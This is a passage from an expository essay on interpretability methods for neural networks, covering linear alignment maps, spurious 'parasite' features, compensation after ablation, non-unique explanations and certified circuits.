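A perfect score with an unrestricted map is no evidence for an algorithm, because every rival algorithm could get the same score. The score becomes evidence only if the experimenter can say beforehand which maps are acceptable. Most researchers accept only linear maps, because they believe that networks represent features as directions. This belief, called the linear representation hypothesis, is background knowledge in the same sense as Harvey's belief about what causes the pulse. Someone who rejects the hypothesis can accept all the measurements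 and still deny that they show the network implements the algorithm.

A fair amount of evidence suggests that neural networks represent concepts linearly. Researchers have built many methods that read a concept from a direction, erase it or use it to steer the model, and these often work. Sutter and colleagues also followed the largest Pythia model through its training. It began to master the indirect object task after about 3,000 training steps. The accuracy of the linear map rose roughly alongside this ability and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, while the most complex non-linear map was nearly perfect throughout, including before training. The researchers say that this inclines them towards linearity, but that they can't justify the inference formally. However, the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it may have been doing part of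 the task too.

There is also evidence against the assumption that neural networks represent information linearly. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models represent the days of the week on a circle, and Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that they represent numbers on a helix. Jennifer White and colleagues recovered the grammatical structure of sentences better with non-linear methods than with linear ones. Róbert Csordás and colleagues found that recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, use non-linear codes to store it.

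Some of these findings conflict only with a strict version of the hypothesis. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn argue that linearity means features add together and vary in strength, which allows a single feature to occupy several dimensions. The circles in the clock-arithmetic networks, for instance, each lie in a plane that a linear map can pick out, but a researcher who allows only one direction per variable would miss them.

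So the assumption seems to be a good approximation for many features and wrong for others. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case whether there is reason to believe it. This is sensible, but researchers must then know something about how a network represents a feature before they can test whether the network uses it.

### Spurious features that pass with linear maps

Restricting the map doesn't remove the problem completely. In the 2026 paper, Sutter and colleagues imagine a language model that correctly matches verbs to singular and plural subjects, and add a unit that is −1 if the subject is a man and +1 if it is a woman. The unit has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything the model does.

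Suppose the model outputs "is" when the value s of some direction is negative and "are" when it is positive. Any singular subject gives s = −0.5. Let g be the value of the extra unit, which is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman". The experimenter uses a linear map to define two new numbers, u = g + s and v = g − s, and swaps only u. For "the man", u is −1.5 and v is −0.5. For "the woman", u is 0.5. If she copies this value into the sentence about the man, translating back gives g = (0.5 − 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0 and s = (0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.5, so the model now outputs "are". The swap makes it look as though the subject's gender controls the number of the verb, even though the model was built without that connection.

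Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. It needs one direction that separates the inputs and another that changes the output, and the map joins the two. They prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever the inputs are separated clearly enough relative to how far the output direction has to move. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

They then found such features in existing models. A map only slightly more flexible than a rotation made gender appear to control the verb in a Pythia model with a billion parameters. That result is hard to believe, but the case of the carry in Llama 3.1 8B is more worrying because a published benchmark had proposed the carry as a plausible feature. The model gets over 99 per cent of two-digit sums right. Rotations couldn't find the carry, but with the slightly more flexible map, swaps often changed the tens digit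 as the school algorithm predicts.

To find out why, the researchers moved the model's activity to many different points in the plane found with the map. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed only along the other. For a genuine feature, whether a subject is singular or plural in Pythia, the same direction both separated the cases and changed the answer. Removing the whole plane from Llama's activity reduced its accuracy on addition from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, only slightly below the average of 99.12 per cent after removing random planes. Llama could evidently add almost as well without this supposed carry.

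Some readers may ask why the two directions shouldn't count as one feature if they behave like one. A similar argument has been going on since 2023, when Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned that swaps can work by activating a normally dormant pathway. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that an intervention isn't misleading just because it uses such a pathway. The parasite result strengthens Makelov's side, because the swap succeeds but the removal does almost nothing. A real carry should matter in both tests, unless the model has a backup for it.

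### Choosing the units

Before choosing a map, an experimenter has to decide what kind of thing might play a role in the mechanism, such as single units, attention heads, directions, or patterns across a whole layer. Hu and colleagues argue that she should treat this choice as a hypothesis. Researchers tend to assume that a behaviour is organised at whatever level their method happens to give good results.

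The evidence is mixed on how much single units reveal about a network. David Bau and colleagues found single units in image networks that respond to recognisable things, and changing those units altered the network's behaviour. But Ari Morcos and colleagues found that how selectively a unit responds is sometimes a poor guide to how much the network's performance depends on it. Mattia Rigotti and colleagues recorded neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, and could still tell which task an animal was doing after excluding the neurons that individually responded to the task. Someone who looked only at selective neurons would have missed much of this information.

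Many researchers now use features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activity from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. These features are often easier to interpret than single units, but Patrick Leask and colleagues found in 2025 that they aren't the only way to divide up the activity. Hu and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, in which training the autoencoder again could produce different individual features, although together they covered much the same part of the activity. A mechanism described using these features may therefore depend partly on which training run produced them.

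Hu and colleagues suggest checking the levels on either side of the one being studied. If a single unit seems to represent something, the experimenter can test whether the rest of the layer also represents it. If a pattern across the layer seems to matter, she can test whether a few units are enough. She also has to check that the network uses the information. Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues showed that models can encode grammatical properties that their task doesn't require. Parasite features can arise from the directions that encode such properties.

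### What happens after a removal

Researchers often test a component by removing it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the usual definitions: a component is necessary if the behaviour disappears without it, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Necessity and sufficiency are harder to establish than they sound, because the rest of the network responds to the change.

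Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found in 2024 that when they removed an attention head, later parts of the network partly compensated for the loss, by an amount that varied between inputs. This resembles the compensation that McGrath and colleagues saw when they removed whole layers of Chinchilla. If later layers restore 70 per cent of the loss, a component that contributes ten points to the right answer will seem to contribute three. If they restore 90 per cent on other inputs, it will seem to contribute one. An experimenter could easily conclude that the component does different things on the two sets of inputs, when only the compensation differs.

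Compensation also weakens the evidence against Llama's carry. The plane that Sutter and colleagues removed might have mattered, and later layers might have compensated for its removal. They accept this possibility, so they rely on the separate diagonals as well as the removal. Conversely, a disturbance can make a component look more important than it is, as when silencing Nif disrupted a zebra finch's song.

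According to McCormick, researchers who draw conclusions from swapping activity assume that the components they target account for every route from the input to the behaviour, that the swap doesn't activate a route that is normally idle, and that their score measures the property they care about. Hu and colleagues cite work by Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda in which the results of swaps varied with the choice of score and with how the researchers had altered the input. McCormick wants researchers to state their assumptions so that others can check them, but he doesn't claim that the assumptions are usually false.

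### Whether there has to be one explanation

One response is that we don't need a unique explanation. Classical mechanics has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations, which start from different quantities and predict the same motions. Méloux and colleagues consider the view that an explanation of a network is likewise good enough if it lets people predict and control what the network does. Wu and colleagues defended distributed alignment search partly on these grounds.

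By contrast, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network contains one correct explanation of its own behaviour, which is the computation it performs on its learned representations. They count an explanation as faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activity at each layer. This rules out an algorithm that produces the same outputs through different steps. But matching a variable called "carry" to a layer of several thousand numbers requires a translation between them, so the researcher still has to decide which translations are acceptable.

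The pragmatic view is reasonable if its supporters say what an explanation should let researchers predict and control. An engineer who believed that Llama carries when it adds could use that explanation to change answers by ten, which is a kind of control. But if she deleted the plane to stop the model from carrying, it would add almost as well as before. The non-linear map for the untrained Pythia models predicted the effects of swaps perfectly until the names changed. Requiring several kinds of control, and accurate predictions about new inputs, would have revealed the problems with both explanations. Some explanations may pass every such test and still conflict, as the two formulations of mechanics do, and then it may not matter much which one a researcher uses.

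### Simple maps and untrained networks

A critic could accept that there are many explanations and prefer the simplest. Researchers had much the same debate about probes, which are small programs that learn to read a property from a network's activity. A complex enough probe can learn the task itself, so a high score doesn't show that the network represents the property in any useful way. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels. Others proposed plotting accuracy against complexity, or measuring how long a description the probe needs. Sutter and colleagues wrote in 2025 that this debate was never resolved and that alignment maps have revived it.

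Simplicity can rule out the worst maps, but it helps less in choosing among the maps or circuits that remain. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring circuits with fewer parts still left more than one explanation, and they doubt that one extra unit is reason enough to reject an entirely different explanation. The maps that found parasite features were also simple by most standards, since they added only a stretch in two dimensions to an ordinary rotation.

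Comparing a trained network with an untrained one is often more informative. If a map scores equally well on both, the score can't be evidence of anything the network learned. This test would have ruled out the 100 per cent scores on the indirect object task as such evidence. The linear map does better on this test, because its accuracy on the task improved as the model learned.

However, comparing the trained network with an untrained one can fail to expose a spurious feature. A parasite feature needs a direction that controls the output, and a network may acquire a clear direction of this kind only through training. A map might therefore score badly on the untrained network and well on the trained one, even though the feature it finds is spurious. The researcher would also need to try the same map on a feature that the trained network almost certainly doesn't use. For example, she could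 test whether the map finds that the network uses gender to choose a verb's number. If the map finds that connection as easily as the one she is interested in, she has little reason to trust the map.

### Networks with a known mechanism

An obvious way to test a method is to try it on a network with a mechanism that someone built in. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind released Tracr, which turns a short human-written program into the weights of a transformer. Arthur Conmy and colleagues reported the same year that their automated method for finding circuits fully recovered the circuit of a toy model. Such results show that a method can find a circuit that exists, but not what it would return if the circuit were absent, so researchers also need networks that lack the proposed mechanism. One example is the model with an inert gender unit, on which distributed alignment search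 can fail.

A benchmark can't play this role if its right answers are only hypotheses. The Llama benchmark included a carry because the school algorithm is a plausible way to add. A method that found this carry would have scored better than one that didn't, although the carry may well have been spurious.

A method may find a planted mechanism only because the designed network is tidy. People write programs with separate steps and clear variables, while trained networks often spread a function over many units that also do other things. Failure on a designed system is more informative, as it was with Jonas and Kording's microprocessor.

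### Circuits that stay the same when the data change

Circuit-finding methods start from a set of examples of the behaviour, such as photographs of crocodiles. Replacing a few examples with equally good ones can greatly change the resulting circuit. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) describe a way to prevent this that works with any existing method. They delete examples at random, run the method on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. They keep a component only if the method includes it in nearly every run.

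This comes with a guarantee. If p is the probability of deleting each example and τ is the share of runs in which the method has to agree about a component, the decision stays the same after up to r changes to the examples, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) ÷ log p, rounded down

and a change means adding, removing or replacing one example. The statement holds with 99.9 per cent confidence. In their main tests on images, p was 0.6 and τ was 0.95, which gives r = 1. Raising p to 0.99 would give r = 59, but then only about one example in a hundred survives each deletion, so the method needs a large collection to start with.

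The resulting circuits were smaller and scored at least as well as ordinary ones:

| Test | Whole network | Ordinary circuit (share of network) | Certified circuit (share of network) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 78% | 83% (70%) | 95% (34%) |
| Photographs chosen to be difficult | 7% | 60% (40%) | 94% (34%) |
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 | 100% | 100% (30%) | 100% (13%) |
| Comparing numbers, GPT-2 | 100% | 100% (4%) | 100% (1%) |

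The GPT-2 results are impressive because the circuits do the same tasks as the whole model with far fewer connections. The photograph results are harder to interpret because the researchers tested each circuit only on pictures of its own subject, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100 per cent. On the difficult photographs, the certified circuits were right 94 per cent of the time and the whole network 7 per cent, so the circuits weren't reproducing the network's behaviour on those pictures. A crocodile circuit may still contain the parts that respond to crocodiles. When Anani and colleagues examined circuits for digital watches, the units they had kept responded to faces and dials, and many of those they had dropped responded to hands and wrists.

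Another 2026 method, by Itamar Hadad and colleagues, starts with a fixed circuit and proves that the circuit stays faithful to the network when the inputs change slightly. So far, the method has worked only on small models.

Testing for stability is a good way to reject circuits that depend on a few examples, but a stable explanation isn't necessarily unique. A program that searched Méloux and colleagues' XOR network in a fixed order and always returned the first working circuit would give perfectly stable results, even though 84 other circuits also work. Researchers can get stronger evidence by training the network again from different random weights, or by comparing models of different sizes. Hu and colleagues cite two studies from 2024, by Curt Tigges and colleagues and by Jack Merullo and colleagues, in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant across training, tasks or model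 sizes while its components changed. In such cases, a description of the algorithm may apply to many networks, but researchers have to check a list of attention heads again for each one.
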